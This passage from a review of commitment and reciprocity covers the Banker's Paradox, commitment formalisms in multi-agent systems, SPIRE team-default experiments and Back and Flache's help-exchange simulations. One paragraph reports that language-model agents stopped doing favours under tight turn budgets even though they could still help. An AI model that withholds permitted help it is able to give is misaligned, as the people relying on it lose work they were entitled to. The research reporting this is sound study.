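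Food and shelter are goods in this classification. Commitment is closer to love, but the help it leads to may be quite impersonal. In the worked example, B's help is worth no more than C's, because A avoids a loss of 20 points whoever helps. B matters because B will help A and C may not. If ten other agents were equally committed to A, and rarely in need at the same time, A would lose little by losing B. After a bereavement, however, A may want comfort from B in particular and get little from ten kind strangers. Human friendships probably involve both kinds of dependence on the partner, but most simulations of help exchange include only dependence on the partner's willingness to help.

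An agent that depends on a partner only because few others will help can protect itself by finding more partners. This does not work if the agent values the help because it comes from that particular partner, in which case it may rationally stay even when others offer more.

### The Banker's Paradox

Bankers are often accused of lending only to people who don't need the money. They do this because the people who need it most are also the worst credit risks. Tooby and Cosmides argue that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced the same problem, which they call the Banker's Paradox. Someone with a serious injury needed help badly but looked unlikely to repay it, so help was hardest to get when it mattered most. A potential helper had to consider whether the other person would be able to repay as well as willing, since even an honest friend couldn't return the help if they died.

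Need does not always make someone a poor investment, however. Tooby and Cosmides compare holding out a branch to a drowning person with nursing somebody through months of life-threatening illness. Their reasoning can be put as an inequality. Suppose that help costs B an amount c and raises A's probability of recovery from s₀ to s₁, and that A's recovery is worth V to B. Helping pays for B when

c < (s₁ − s₀)V.

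If V is 100, a branch that takes 1 point from B and raises the probability of survival from 0.1 to 0.9 gives B an expected return of 80. Months of nursing that take 50 points and raise it from 0.2 to 0.3 return only 10. B also gains more by helping the drowning person than by helping somebody standing safely on the bank, whose survival B's help would hardly affect.

V depends on how easily B could replace A. Suppose Z provides B with benefits worth 10, but B could get 9 from somebody else if Z died. Y provides benefits worth only 6, but B couldn't get them from anyone else. B would lose 1 if Z died and 6 if Y died, so B should make more effort to save Y. Tooby and Cosmides infer that natural selection would have favoured people who wanted others to value them as individuals, who cultivated skills that their companions lacked, and who grew jealous when a rival with similar skills appeared.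 They knew of no experiments specifically on these traits. Their examples from everyday life are suggestive, but a desire to be special could have other origins.

The inequality doesn't include the balance of past favours. B might rescue a friend who owed ten favours and abandon one who owed none, if the first was easier to save or harder to replace. This condition concerns what A can provide in future, so it differs both from a scorekeeper's and from the Commitment strategy of de Vos and colleagues, which takes no account of a partner's prospects. Tooby and Cosmides propose that selection produced feelings, including pleasure in helping a friend without looking for a return, that tended to be beneficial under ancestral conditions. They don't think that friends consciously make such calculations, and people moved by those feelings might go on helping a friend who could never help them in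 return.

Some evidence suggests that people apply different rules to different kinds of need. The John Templeton Foundation describes research by Lee Cronk and Athena Aktipis among cattle ranchers in southern Arizona. The ranchers shared labour mostly reciprocally for predictable work, such as branding cattle. In unpredictable emergencies they helped and, according to Cronk, expected no repayment. He explains that they want to keep every ranch in the community going because they need each other. This fits the inequality well, since a ranch that fails can no longer help its neighbours, but it is not clear evidence of commitment to a particular partner, because the ranchers may feel an obligation to the whole community.

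Aktipis also built a simulation of osotua, a system of mutual help among the Maasai, and was surprised by how large an advantage individuals and groups gained from helping those in need. The worked example suggests one reason for this advantage. When an unmet need does twenty times as much harm as giving help, even a modest improvement in a partner's chance of surviving to help again can make helping worthwhile.

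### When a partner has nothing to give

One might object that commitment is worthless unless the partner has first-order resources. B may be completely devoted to A, but if B has no food, A goes hungry. This is true of any single occasion. Let w be the probability that B is willing to help and m the probability that B has the means, and treat the two as independent. A's expected benefit from B per round is then

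p × w × m × d.

In the worked example, B is always willing and has the means in 0.8 of rounds, which gives 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 × 20 = 3.2. The result is 0 if either m or w is 0, so a full larder is useless to A if B is unwilling to share it.

Two simulations separate the factors. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses a pair of agents, of which only one, the Possessor, has access to food. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner, which can do nothing but wait. If the Possessor responds only to its own energy needs, eating is always the better choice and it never shares. The researchers therefore give it a combined drive,

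D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner),

where w is now the weight that it gives to the Partner's need. With a suitable weight, it shares the food and keeps both agents well supplied.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) reports a similar result in a harder task, where the Possessor has to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the Partner. An agent that could observe the Partner's state never helped if its own drive did not include that state. At low load, an agent whose drive did include it delivered the food in nine steps and rescued the Partner in every run, and a weight of 0.25 was enough. At medium and high load, no weight that the researchers tried saved the Partner in time, so willingness to help mattered only when rescue was feasible. The help did not depend on the Partner helping in return in either simulation, so both are evidence about readiness to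 help in general, not about commitment in the sense used here.

Scarcity can also reduce willingness to help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents built on language models did favours 86% of the time with a budget of 15 turns per task, 43% with eight turns and 0% with four. An explicit instruction to help raised the rate at four turns to 87%, so the agents had the means to help even at the smallest budget, and their refusals were not due to a lack of resources.

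The objection is much weaker over a longer period. B may have nothing to spare this month and plenty next month, and a commitment that survives the shortage will then be valuable again. B may also have useful skills or information when it has no food. It may have partners of its own, too. If C is committed to B, B can ask C for food on A's behalf, as one of Boissevain's brokers would, but this works only if C, or someone C can ask, has some.

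## Commitment enters distributed AI, 1982 to 2005

Distributed artificial intelligence is the branch of AI in which several programs work on a problem together. Schulz-Schaeffer describes a system from the early 1980s that tracked vehicles with listening stations spread over an area. Each station followed the vehicles it could hear, and the stations then combined their findings into a map of movements across the whole area. A station therefore needs results that it can't produce itself. Researchers wanted to build systems without a central controller that could order other stations to supply those results. They wanted to use programs that choose their own actions, which they called agents, so they had to explain how one agent could rely on another.

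Early researchers in distributed AI mostly assumed that agents would cooperate. Many of their systems contained only "benevolent" agents, which did whatever other agents asked. In the contract net protocol, from the same period, an agent announced a task, other agents submitted bids (for example, the time they would need), and the first agent chose among them. Designers did not have to worry that the winner would accept the task and then not do it. Schulz-Schaeffer explains that this was reasonable because a team that writes all the agents itself has no reason to write one that can break its word and then invent a way to stop it. In an open system, however, anyone may add their own agent. Each agent knows only what the others tell it about themselves, and some of them may be incompetent or dishonest.

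Richard Fikes, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, started from office work, in which people rely on one another without a fixed plan for every case. In *A Commitment-Based Framework For Describing Informal Cooperative Work*, a conference paper whose journal version followed in 1982, Fikes (1981) defined an agent's work as making and fulfilling commitments, or obligations, to other agents. For Fikes, tasks are only the agreed means of fulfilling these obligations, and the agents involved decide in each situation whether and how a task applies. Suppose a clerk has promised to get an order to a customer by Friday, and the usual procedure is to send the warehouse a form. If there are no forms left, the clerk can phone instead. To look for such an alternative, a program would need to represent what the clerk owed and to whom, as well as the procedure.

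Other researchers turned to the social sciences for ideas about organisations. In 1990 Alan Bond published a computational model of organisations of cooperating agents, which Schulz-Schaeffer counts among the pioneering work on commitment in the field. A year later Les Gasser argued that distributed AI needed a social conception of knowledge and action. Munindar Singh traces his account partly to the standard operating procedures that Herbert Simon had described in human organisations. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of a nurse who treats a collapsed patient with the specified dose of the recommended drug. The nurse has acted correctly even if the patient dies, because the organisation expects the nurse to follow this procedure and can't expect a guaranteed cure. Such cases led Singh to the idea of a commitment that a member owes to an organisation.

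These obligations differ from Becker's side bets, which can hold someone to a course of action without any promise or duty. Side bets can hold programs too. If other agents have built their plans around agent A's plan, A may lose their cooperation by changing it, even if A never promised to keep to it. Most of the later formal work, however, was about intentions and promises.

### From intentions to conventions

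Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an influential formal account of commitment within a single agent in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Its central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal to bring about p for a reason q if it believes p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and will keep this goal until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds. Suppose A has a persistent goal to copy B's files because B has asked for a copy. A will not drop the goal just because a more attractive job comes along, but will drop it if it believes that it has made the copy, that the files are gone for good, or that B has withdrawn the request.

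Cohen and Levesque's definition uses commitment in the philosophers' sense of sticking to one's own intention, which needs no partner. It fits both readings of reciprocal help, depending on what q is. If A's goal of helping B depends only on B's need, A will keep helping however many favours B owes, as a bonding agent would. If the goal also depends on the favours between them being in balance, A will stop when B owes A favours.

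The definition also doesn't require A to tell B anything. If A drops the goal because its disk has failed, B may go on waiting for the copy. Nick Jennings dealt with this problem in *Commitments and Conventions* (1993). In his account, a commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule about when to reconsider the pledge and whether to keep, change or abandon it. Social conventions govern how an agent treats the others in the meantime. For instance, an agent that abandons a shared task may have to tell its partners. If A told B, B could ask someone else for the copy.

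Jennings thought commitments mattered most because they let agents make assumptions about what others will do when nobody is in overall control. Schulz-Schaeffer also quotes his bolder claim that all coordination ultimately reduces to joint commitments and social conventions. This is hard to accept without stretching the meaning of those terms. If designers program every robot in a building to keep to the right, the robots will avoid head-on collisions even though none has pledged anything to the others.

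To describe teams, researchers often combined the members' intentions with mutual belief. A and B mutually believe something if each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that agents generally can't reach this state by exchanging messages that may take any length of time to arrive. If A tells B that it will copy the files, A doesn't know whether B has received the message. B can acknowledge it, but then B doesn't know whether A has received the acknowledgement, and each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt. Singh adds that promises would be absurdly fragile if they consisted of mutual beliefs. A seller could escape a sale because the buyer had come to doubt, a hundred levels up, what the seller believed about the buyer's beliefs.

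### Owing something to a partner

In 1995 Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished an agent's internal commitment, its own intention to act, from its social commitment, which it has to another agent. If A has a social commitment to B to copy B's files, B can hold A to it and complain if A fails. According to Singh, Castelfranchi also requires B to accept the commitment before it takes effect. Otherwise A could "commit" itself to harming B, and a threat would count as a social commitment.

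Singh disagrees. A shop's offer is valid while the customer is still considering it, and the customer can take it up without first accepting it as an offer. If no commitment existed before acceptance, it would be unclear how to describe the period when the shop already has to supply the goods if the customer says yes. If the commitment is a threat, B can ignore it or release A from it, and a malicious A could harm B anyway. Singh's view is more convenient for offers, and it has few drawbacks, since his notation can also express a deal that depends on the other side's agreement.

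Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wrote a social commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Here x, the debtor, owes it to y, the creditor, to bring about p, and both belong to a group G that can settle disputes between them. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. A shipper may owe it to a merchant to deliver a parcel to the merchant's customer. Singh's later work emphasises the condition and gives it a place of its own:

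C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes about. An unconditional promise is the special case in which the antecedent is "true".

Suppose A and B are programs that manage different groups of computers. A has lost some files that only B can restore, and sends B a message: "If you restore my files today, I will run your backups on Friday." This creates the commitment C(A, B, restore, backup). What happens to it next depends on what the two agents do.

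| Event | State of A's social commitment |
|---|---|
| A sends the message | It exists, but A doesn't yet owe the backup |
| B lets the day pass without restoring the files | The condition has failed, and A owes nothing |
| B restores the files | "Detached": A now owes the backup unconditionally |
| A runs the backup on Friday | "Discharged": A has fulfilled it |
| B has restored the files, but A runs no backup on Friday | A has violated it |

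The notation does not fix the order of events. If A runs the backup before B has restored anything, A has already fulfilled its side, and B, who promised nothing, owes nothing in return. An A that wants an answer first can use a nested commitment,

C(A, B, C(B, A, backup, restore), backup),

which means "I will run your backup if you promise to restore my files once I have done so." Once B makes that promise, A has to run the backup. Once A has run it, B has to restore the files. Each agent is now debtor in one commitment and creditor in the other.

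Besides creating and discharging social commitments, agents can pass them on or end them. B can release A from the backup, or assign the commitment to another creditor, C, so that A has to run C's backup instead. The duty can also move to a new debtor. A can cancel, but Singh expects the group to penalise cancellations it considers unjustified. An online marketplace might forgive a merchant who refunds the customer after a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but expel one who cancels because prices have gone up. Singh prefers such penalties to designing agents that cannot break their commitments, because the people who set the rules of an open system don't write all the agents in it. Researchers later used evolutionary models to examine when agreements with penalties can spread.

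The same notation can state both readings of reciprocity. Consider

C(A, B, B has helped A once, A helps B whenever B is in need and A can help).

B's first favour permanently satisfies the antecedent. From then on, A owes help on every occasion, and B doesn't have to return any of it. This turns the Commitment strategy of de Vos and colleagues into an obligation. A scorekeeper would instead make a new promise for each occasion, with the antecedent "B owes A nothing". If B already owes A help and asks again, refusing would violate the first promise but not the second. Singh's formalism thus makes the difference between bonding and strict reciprocity exact and possible to check from a record of events, though it gives no reason to prefer either.

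### Breaking the deadlock

The formalism also assumes that agents have a reason to make promises. Schulz-Schaeffer supplies one by starting from the deadlock of double contingency, in which what agent A does depends on what agent B does, and vice versa. A can't control B, so it can only make its own behaviour more predictable.

If A announces unconditionally, "I will do P whenever situation S occurs," B may have no use for P, and A may go on doing P without getting anything in return. Adding "provided that you do Q" keeps A from doing P for nothing, but it gives B a reason to do Q only if B wants the result that P and Q produce together. A therefore has to choose a P that B wants for its own reasons. In the example of the two programs, B has no interest in A's lost files but wants its own backups done. Once A offers to run the backups if B restores the files, both agents want B to restore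 them, A because it needs the files and B because it will get its backups. A's conditional self-commitment has created a common interest.

The conditions for success that Schulz-Schaeffer lists (resources, knowledge of the other's interests, and trust) can be combined in an inequality. Let k be what Q takes from B, v what P is worth to B, and t the probability, in B's estimation, that A will do P afterwards. On average, B gains by doing Q if

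tv > k.

If the backups are worth 10 to B and restoring the files takes 4, B should accept when t, its estimate of the chance that A will keep its word, is above 0.4. If B knows that A has no disk space for the backups, t is 0 and the offer is useless. If A has misjudged B's interests and the backups are worth only 3 to B, the offer will fail even if B trusts A completely. If B puts t at 0.3, the offer will fail even if A is honest and the backups are worth 10. B also can't accept if it has no way to restore the files.

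Trust is the hardest of these to explain. Once B has restored the files, A has what it wanted, and running the backups is just extra work. If the two will never meet again and nobody will punish A, a self-interested A would break its promise. If B foresees this, it sets t to 0, and the deadlock returns. The announcement is therefore not enough by itself, but it works if A has something to lose by breaking its word or is the kind of agent that keeps it. Schulz-Schaeffer mentions that most early technical accounts avoided the problem by assuming that agents act in good faith, promising only what they can do and intend to do.

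Schulz-Schaeffer's own solution is that trust in promises comes to depend on institutions and on other people's experience. Someone who moves to a new town and needs a dentist, for example, will ask the neighbours, who know from their own treatment whether a dentist keeps promises. In a simulation by Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), agents that followed a norm were much better at identifying cheats when they shared their experiences than when each relied on its own. But a user can delete a software agent that has a bad reputation and start a new one, or create extra agents to recommend the original. Schulz-Schaeffer concludes that rules for open systems must make users responsible for what their agents do.

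A threat can have the same form as an offer, as in "I will harm you unless you obey." If B gives in, the two have coordinated their actions, but B has only avoided a harm that A would have caused. Conditional self-commitment therefore covers more than help in return for help. It is also more limited in time, since A's offer to B covers one backup and A may have no interest in B after Friday.

### Agents that can abandon their team

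Barbara Grosz and several collaborators studied how agents decide when to break a commitment, using SPIRE, a simulation of a team that works together for many weeks. Every week a scheduler assigns the team's tasks, and randomly chosen agents then receive outside offers that conflict with their tasks and are worth more on average. An agent that accepts an offer defaults on its task, and a free teammate takes the task over if there is one. The researchers had in mind teams that maintain computer networks, where someone who had promised to upgrade an operating system might get the chance to hear a lecture by a Nobel Prize winner.

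Each default causes a loss that all team members share equally. Suppose a default loses a team of 12 agents 60 points, nobody can take over the task, and the outside offer is worth 20 points more than the task. The agent that leaves gains 20 points and loses only 5 as its share, so it comes out 15 ahead. The team as a whole, including that agent, is 40 points worse off.

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, gave the agents another motive besides income. Each agent awards itself "brownie points" when it stays with the team and deducts them when it defaults. If the task is worth v and the offer u, staying earns u/v points and defaulting takes away v²/u. Turning down a good offer for the sake of a minor task therefore earns the most, and abandoning an important task for a slightly better offer loses the most. The agent calculates its income and its points for both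 options, scales each so that the better option scores 1, and chooses the option with the higher value of

(1 − w) × income + w × points.

The weight w is between 0 and 1. An agent with a weight of 0 considers only its income, including how a default would affect the tasks it gets in later weeks.

Suppose an agent with 100 points has a task worth 50 and an offer worth 100. If it stays, it will have 102 points and expects a total income of 160. If it leaves, it will have 75 points and expects 200. It will leave when the weight w is below about 0.43 and stay when w is higher. If it had 1,000 points, it would leave whenever w was below about 0.88, because 25 points would be a small part of its total. A long record of loyalty therefore makes a SPIRE agent more willing to default, the opposite of what we would expect if loyalty reflected a growing attachment.

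Glass and Grosz expected the team's total income, including outside offers, to be highest at a weight close to 1. In a busy team, with 12 agents and 10 tasks per time slot, it peaked at 0.3, although the differences from neighbouring weights were within the margin of error. Agents with very high weights had turned down offers worth more than the team would have lost if they had accepted, and agents with very low weights had left too often. With only two or six tasks per slot, total income seemed to be highest at a weight of 0 and varied little over a wide range of higher weights. Income from the team's own tasks, however, rose steadily with the weight. The best weight therefore depends on how busy the team is and on whether its designer wants the highest total income or wants the team's own work done.

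The shadow of the future also affected how often agents defaulted. When agents knew that the collaboration would end after 52 weeks, they began to default more often about ten weeks before the end, and by the last week they defaulted nearly three times as often as agents with no known end date. Glass and Grosz recommend that designers never let agents know exactly how long a team will last.

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, used teams of 60 agents to compare two ways of penalising defaults. Under one policy, the scheduler ranked agents by their past reliability and gave the most valuable tasks to the highest ranked. Under the other, agents were paid less for some tasks, and the reduction depended mainly on their own record. With the best settings for how much agents valued future income, average individual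 income was highest when agents gave concern for the team a weight of 0.1 under the ranking policy and 0 under the pay policy. The researchers suspect that this is because agents could predict their losses more accurately under the pay policy. If so, concern for the team was useful partly because it made agents more reluctant to default when they couldn't work out how much a default would hurt them later.

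Grosz and colleagues also mixed agents of different kinds under the ranking policy. Agents with a weight of 0 earned slightly more than loyal teammates with a weight of 0.1, because the loyal agents kept down the costs that everyone shared. Yet both kinds earned more as the proportion of loyal agents rose, and a team of only loyal agents did better than a team with none. This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an agent gained little by being less loyal. Grosz and colleagues infer that designers would gain little by building less responsible agents. That inference depends on how the team divides its costs. They note that charging the whole cost to the defaulter would effectively stop defaults, but would considerably reduce individual income.

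Brownie points are a form of readiness to help a team, regardless of how the teammates behave. An agent earns the same points for staying with colleagues who have never let it down as for staying with colleagues who leave every week. The only reciprocity is in the policies, which reward reliable agents with better tasks or pay. The finding about intermediate weights is therefore evidence that limited loyalty to a group can be better than either extreme, but it doesn't show how A should treat a particular partner who has fallen behind.

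### Promises without readiness, and readiness without promises

An agent can owe help that it isn't ready to give. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a social commitment to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of putting all of them on board. It may expect at least 20 not to turn up, so it need not be deceiving anyone. A seller who offers a camera only to keep the buyer away from a competitor is deceiving the buyer, but still owes the camera. If social commitments required a matching intention, the buyer could have no complaint against a seller who never meant to deliver.

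An agent can also have a policy of cooperating without being committed to keeping it. Singh (1999) describes an agent whose policy is to do whatever others ask. Each time it accepts a request, it owes that favour to whoever asked. But it has promised nobody that it will keep the policy, so it could drop it without wronging anyone. The same is true of A if it has helped B for years in return for B's help but has never said it would continue.

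B can establish what A owes from their messages and what happened afterwards, without knowing anything about A's beliefs or goals. Singh regards this as a great advantage in open systems, where an agent's internal workings are private. The same evidence can be misleading about how A is disposed towards B. A trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and then forgets has violated a social commitment but may be as willing to help as ever. An agent that keeps every promise may do so only because the marketplace would otherwise expel it.

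A promise and a disposition to cooperate also differ when circumstances change. A promise covers only what its wording covers. When A and B agreed on backups, neither may have considered a flood in B's building. They could add promises for floods and fires, or A could promise help in any emergency, but they would then have to agree on what counts as an emergency and how much help A must give. If A is instead disposed to help B, provided that B helps in return, A can respond to the flood without an earlier agreement about it.

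## Testing commitment against many rival strategies, 2006 to 2008

Commitment usually did better than Keeping Books Balanced in the simulations of de Vos and colleagues, but Back and Flache saw two ways in which testing only three strategies could have favored it. The only cheating strategy tested never helped anyone, and a cleverer one might have exploited Commitment's unconditional help. A strategy that kept score but overlooked a few debts might also have beaten Commitment, because it would avoid needless quarrels and still cut off a partner who never repaid. Kollock had found in 1993 that such relaxed accounting does well in repeated games where players make mistakes. De Vos and colleagues also left out simulation runs in which the whole group died, which may have made Commitment look safer than it was.

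Back and Flache kept the same kind of help exchange and usually started with 5 defectors and 20 agents that followed one cooperative strategy. An agent in distress could ask up to two others for help in the same round, and one decision in twenty was random, to allow for misunderstandings and mistakes. When an agent died, its replacement was more likely to follow a strategy whose followers were doing well. A run ended when only one strategy was left, and 2,000 runs of each contest were usually enough.

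### Describing a strategy with numbers

Every agent keeps four counts for each of the others. If A is the agent and B one of the others, the counts are the number of times that A has helped B (EH), A has refused B (ER), B has helped A (AH) and B has refused A (AR). The capital letters E and A stand for ego and alter. A doesn't know how B has treated anyone else. When B asks for help, A calculates the utility of helping:

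U = eh × EH + er × ER + ah × AH + ar × AR.

The lower-case letters are weights, which differ from one strategy to another. (The original formula also has a term for material costs, which is the same in every interaction.) If several agents ask A for help at once, A helps the one with the highest utility, provided this utility reaches a threshold. When A needs help, it uses a second set of four weights to decide whom to ask. There is no threshold for asking, so an agent in distress always asks somebody.

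For Back and Flache, utility here represents A's feelings about the relationship, such as belonging, safety and shame. A acts on these feelings without looking ahead or working out how its choice will affect its chances of survival. Strategies spread when the feelings behind them happen to lead to good results.

Eight weights and a threshold define a strategy. If each of these nine numbers can take only five values, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible strategies, although many of them behave the same way. For example, doubling all the weights and the threshold does not change how a strategy behaves.

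Back and Flache grouped strategies by the signs of their weights:

- Under Commitment, ah is positive and er and ar are zero, both for helping and for asking. An agent prefers partners who have helped it often, and refusals don't affect its feelings.
- Under Fairness, B's favours and A's own refusals make A more willing to help B, while A's favours and B's refusals make it less willing. The signs are the opposite for asking, so A turns to whoever owes it most.
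- Under Defection, none of the weights for helping is positive and at least one is negative. The defectors in the contests never chose to help, and asked others at random.

They then tested particular versions. Weak Commitment counts only the partner's favours, while Strong Commitment also counts the agent's own. Objective Fairness gives everything equal weight. Tolerant Fairness gives double weight to whatever makes the agent more willing to help. Suppose A has helped B five times, B has helped A three times, neither has ever refused, and B now asks again.

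| A's strategy | eh, er, ah, ar | Utility of helping B | Threshold | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Commitment | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | Helps |
| Strong Commitment | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | Helps |
| Objective Fairness | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −5 + 3 = −2 | −1 | Refuses |
| Tolerant Fairness | −1, 2, 2, −1 | −5 + 6 = 1 | −1 | Helps |

Under Tolerant Fairness, if B gives nothing more, A will stop helping once it has done eight favours for B's three, because the utility is then −8 + 6 = −2. Under either version of Commitment, A never stops. Under Objective Fairness, A's refusal is temporary. Refusing adds 1 to A's utility, which brings it back up to the threshold, so A will help the next time B asks.

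The strategies also differ in whom they help first. In an example from Back and Flache, an agent receives requests from two partners at once. It has helped the first partner twice and received help three times, while it and the second partner have each helped the other three times. A Fairness agent helps the first partner because it owes that partner a favour. A Strong Commitment agent has a utility of 5 for the first partner and 6 for the second, so it helps the second, with whom it has exchanged more favours. A Weak Commitment agent has a utility of 3 for both and chooses at random.

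### When helping is worth the cost

Two self-interested agents who follow Grim Trigger benefit from cooperating when c, the loss from giving help, is less than d(1 − p), where d is the loss from going without help and p is the probability of distress in a round. Back and Flache derived this condition before running the simulations, assuming that neither agent can die or find another partner.

Take p = 0.2. Two cooperators continue until both are in distress in the same round, which has a probability of p² = 0.04. They can therefore expect 1/p² − 1 = 24 rounds before this happens. In each of these rounds, the probability that B alone is in distress is

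p(1 − p)/(1 − p²) = 0.16/0.96 = 1/6.

A can thus expect to help B in 24/6 = 4 rounds, and loses 4c by doing so.

Now suppose that A accepts B's help but never gives any. B doesn't discover this until the first round in which B is in distress, which comes after an average of 1/p − 1 = 4 rounds. A then gets no more help, although a cooperator in A's position would still have had some. The round in which B discovers the defection is also subtracted, because A isn't in distress in that round and so misses no help. Such a round occurs with probability 1 − p = 0.8. (Otherwise both are in distress, and a cooperator would have lost B's help at the same moment.) This leaves an average of 24 − 4 − 0.8 = 19.2 rounds in which A can miss help because it defected. A alone is in distress in a sixth of them, so it misses help 3.2 times and loses 3.2d.

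Cooperating is better when 4c < 3.2d, or c < 0.8d. The same steps with p left as a letter give the general condition.

With d = 20, helping is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 16 points from the helper, and in the simulations it took only 1. By this measure the choice between cooperation and defection was fairly easy, although Back and Flache wanted conditions that made it as difficult as possible. Even the least favourable combination of their listed values (d = 5 and p = 0.5) gives a limit of 2.5 points. Cooperation could still fail, because the calculation is for two agents who have only each other, while in a group of 25 a defector can move on to somebody it hasn't yet let down.

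### Contests with defectors

Back and Flache tested seven cooperative strategies, one at a time, against defectors. Besides the four above, they tried two more versions of Commitment that counted favours in both directions but gave double weight to one direction. The seventh was unconditional cooperation, in which an agent helps whoever asks and has no preference among partners.

| Cooperative strategy | Runs in which it displaced the defectors |
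|---|---|
| Commitment, own favours counted double | 72.4% |
| Strong Commitment | 67.7% |
| Commitment, partner's favours counted double | 64.2% |
| Tolerant Fairness | 13.2% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 11.4% |
| Weak Commitment | 5.1% |
| Objective Fairness | 2.5% |

If all strategies did equally well, one that started with 20 of the 25 agents would take over in about 80% of runs by chance. None of the seven strategies reached 80%, so the defectors had some advantage in every contest. Back and Flache attach more importance to the differences between strategies than to the percentages. Most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the one between Tolerant Fairness and unconditional cooperation could be.

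The contests are good evidence that choosing partners well matters more than being willing to help. Unconditional cooperators did poorly, although no strategy can be more generous. This counts against the explanation that Strong Commitment did well simply because it was generous and helping required little sacrifice. Unconditional cooperators have no preference among partners, so they are as likely to help a defector as a friend, and as likely to ask a defector for help. A strategy that gave a weight of 1 to all four counts would also help everyone, but Back and Flache point out that it would be a variant of Commitment, because it would favour the partners it had dealt with most.

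Back and Flache attribute the failure of Objective Fairness to the usual problem with scorekeeping, which is that agents refuse partners who have only been unlucky. The way Fairness agents choose whom to ask may also have hurt them. Suppose an Objective Fairness agent has exchanged one favour each way with B, and has helped D, a defector, twice and been turned down by D three times. Its utility of asking B is 1 − 1 = 0, and its utility of asking D is 2 + 3 = 5. It therefore asks D, and each new refusal raises the utility of asking D again. Tolerance makes the problem worse, since the values for a Tolerant Fairness agent are 1 and 10.

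This seriously weakens the comparison, because agents can keep accounts without behaving in this way. An agent might refuse anyone who owed it two favours but still turn to reliable partners when it needed help itself. The seven strategies didn't include such an agent, which might have done much better than either version of Fairness.

In a further contest, Strong Commitment and Tolerant Fairness each started with 40% of the group, and defectors with 20%. Defectors won 51.0% of the runs, Strong Commitment 46.3% and Tolerant Fairness 2.7%. Strong Commitment's share of wins was slightly above its initial share of the group, while Tolerant Fairness's was far below. Back and Flache think that the Fairness agents weakened the cooperative side by sometimes refusing to help. They also found that some Commitment agents became attached to Fairness agents after a few early favours, which proved a weakness.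 When the balance of favours later became uneven, the Commitment agent kept asking the Fairness agent for help despite repeated refusals, because refusals have no weight in its utility.

### Why close pairs do well

Some cooperative strategies also do better than others when there are no defectors in the group. Back and Flache looked for an explanation in the pattern of requests. A request can fail because the agent receiving it is in distress too, or because that agent helps somebody else who asked at the same time. Agents can't do much about others being in distress, but they can avoid competing for help by spreading their requests well.

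Suppose, for example, that 5 of the 25 agents are in distress and each asks one other agent at random. About 17% of their requests will go to others in distress, and nearly 7% more will fail because two or more agents have asked the same helper. If the agents were in fixed pairs and each asked only its partner, no two would ask the same helper.

Strong Commitment leads to such pairs more quickly. Suppose A has just helped B for the first time. B now prefers A to everyone else under either version of Commitment. If A then falls into distress under Weak Commitment, it has no reason to prefer B, since B hasn't helped it yet. It asks an agent at random, and its request may clash with another. Under Strong Commitment, A counts its own favour to B, so it asks B. If B helps, each becomes the other's first choice.

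Back and Flache called this process dyadization, from "dyad", a group of two. To measure it, they took the share of each agent's interactions that were with its most frequent partner and averaged this over the group. The result would be 1 if every agent had exactly one partner, and about 0.04 if every agent dealt equally with all 24 others. After 200 rounds without defectors, the average was 0.39 for Strong Commitment, 0.29 for Weak Commitment and 0.23 for Tolerant Fairness. Most Strong Commitment agents had one "best friend", while Fairness agents had many weak ties because they changed partners as they turned to whoever owed them most.

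Close pairs also put defectors at a disadvantage. A tie between two Strong Commitment agents strengthens when either helps the other, but in a tie with a defector only one side helps. Back and Flache estimate that the tie between two committed agents grows at least twice as fast as one with a defector. If A and B have each helped the other three times, and A has also helped a defector, D, three times, A's utility is 6 for helping B and 3 for helping D. A therefore helps B when both ask in the same round.

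How much this matters depends on how many agents D can ask. The following estimates assume that the committed agents have all formed pairs, and ignore clashes with other agents' requests. B's request to A succeeds if A isn't in distress, which has a probability of 0.8. D's request to A succeeds only if B isn't in distress either, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If agents can ask only once per round, D goes without help in 36% of the rounds in which it needs help, and B in 20%. D therefore loses 0.16 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.64 points per round relative to B, much more than the roughly 0.2 points it saves by never helping. If each can ask a second agent, D's disadvantage falls to about 0.23 points, roughly what it saves. With a third request, the disadvantage is only about 0.08 points, and D scores higher than B by defecting.

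### Changing the settings

The simulations showed the same tendency. Back and Flache varied the number of others an agent could ask in a round from one to three, and defectors did better as the number rose. It was not obvious in advance that this would help defectors more than cooperators, since every agent gets more chances.

Two other tests gave results that one would not expect from the cost condition. The condition becomes harder to meet as distress becomes more common. With d = 20, the most that an agent should give up by helping falls from 19 points at p = 0.05 to 16 at p = 0.2. In the simulations, however, more frequent distress benefited cooperators, especially those that followed Commitment. Back and Flache explain that agents find good partners sooner, and strengthen those relationships faster, when they need help more often. In the other test, raising agents' starting points from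 50 to 100 helped defectors against all the cooperative strategies, but raising them further made defectors less successful against Commitment than they had been at 50.

In the remaining tests, defectors did better when the loss from helping rose relative to the loss from unmet need, and when there were more defectors at the start. Groups of 10 and 50 gave much the same results as groups of 25. Strategy mattered less when agents acted at random more often. Strong Commitment remained ahead of Weak Commitment and Fairness when the initial share of defectors changed.

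### Two awkward results

Weak Commitment displaced defectors in 5.1% of runs, against 13.2% for Tolerant Fairness. This conflicts with Back and Flache's general conclusion that fairness strategies do much worse than commitment strategies. It also raises a problem for their explanation in terms of close pairs, because Weak Commitment produced closer pairs (a score of 0.29 against 0.23) but still did worse against defectors. Something besides pairing must have affected the results.

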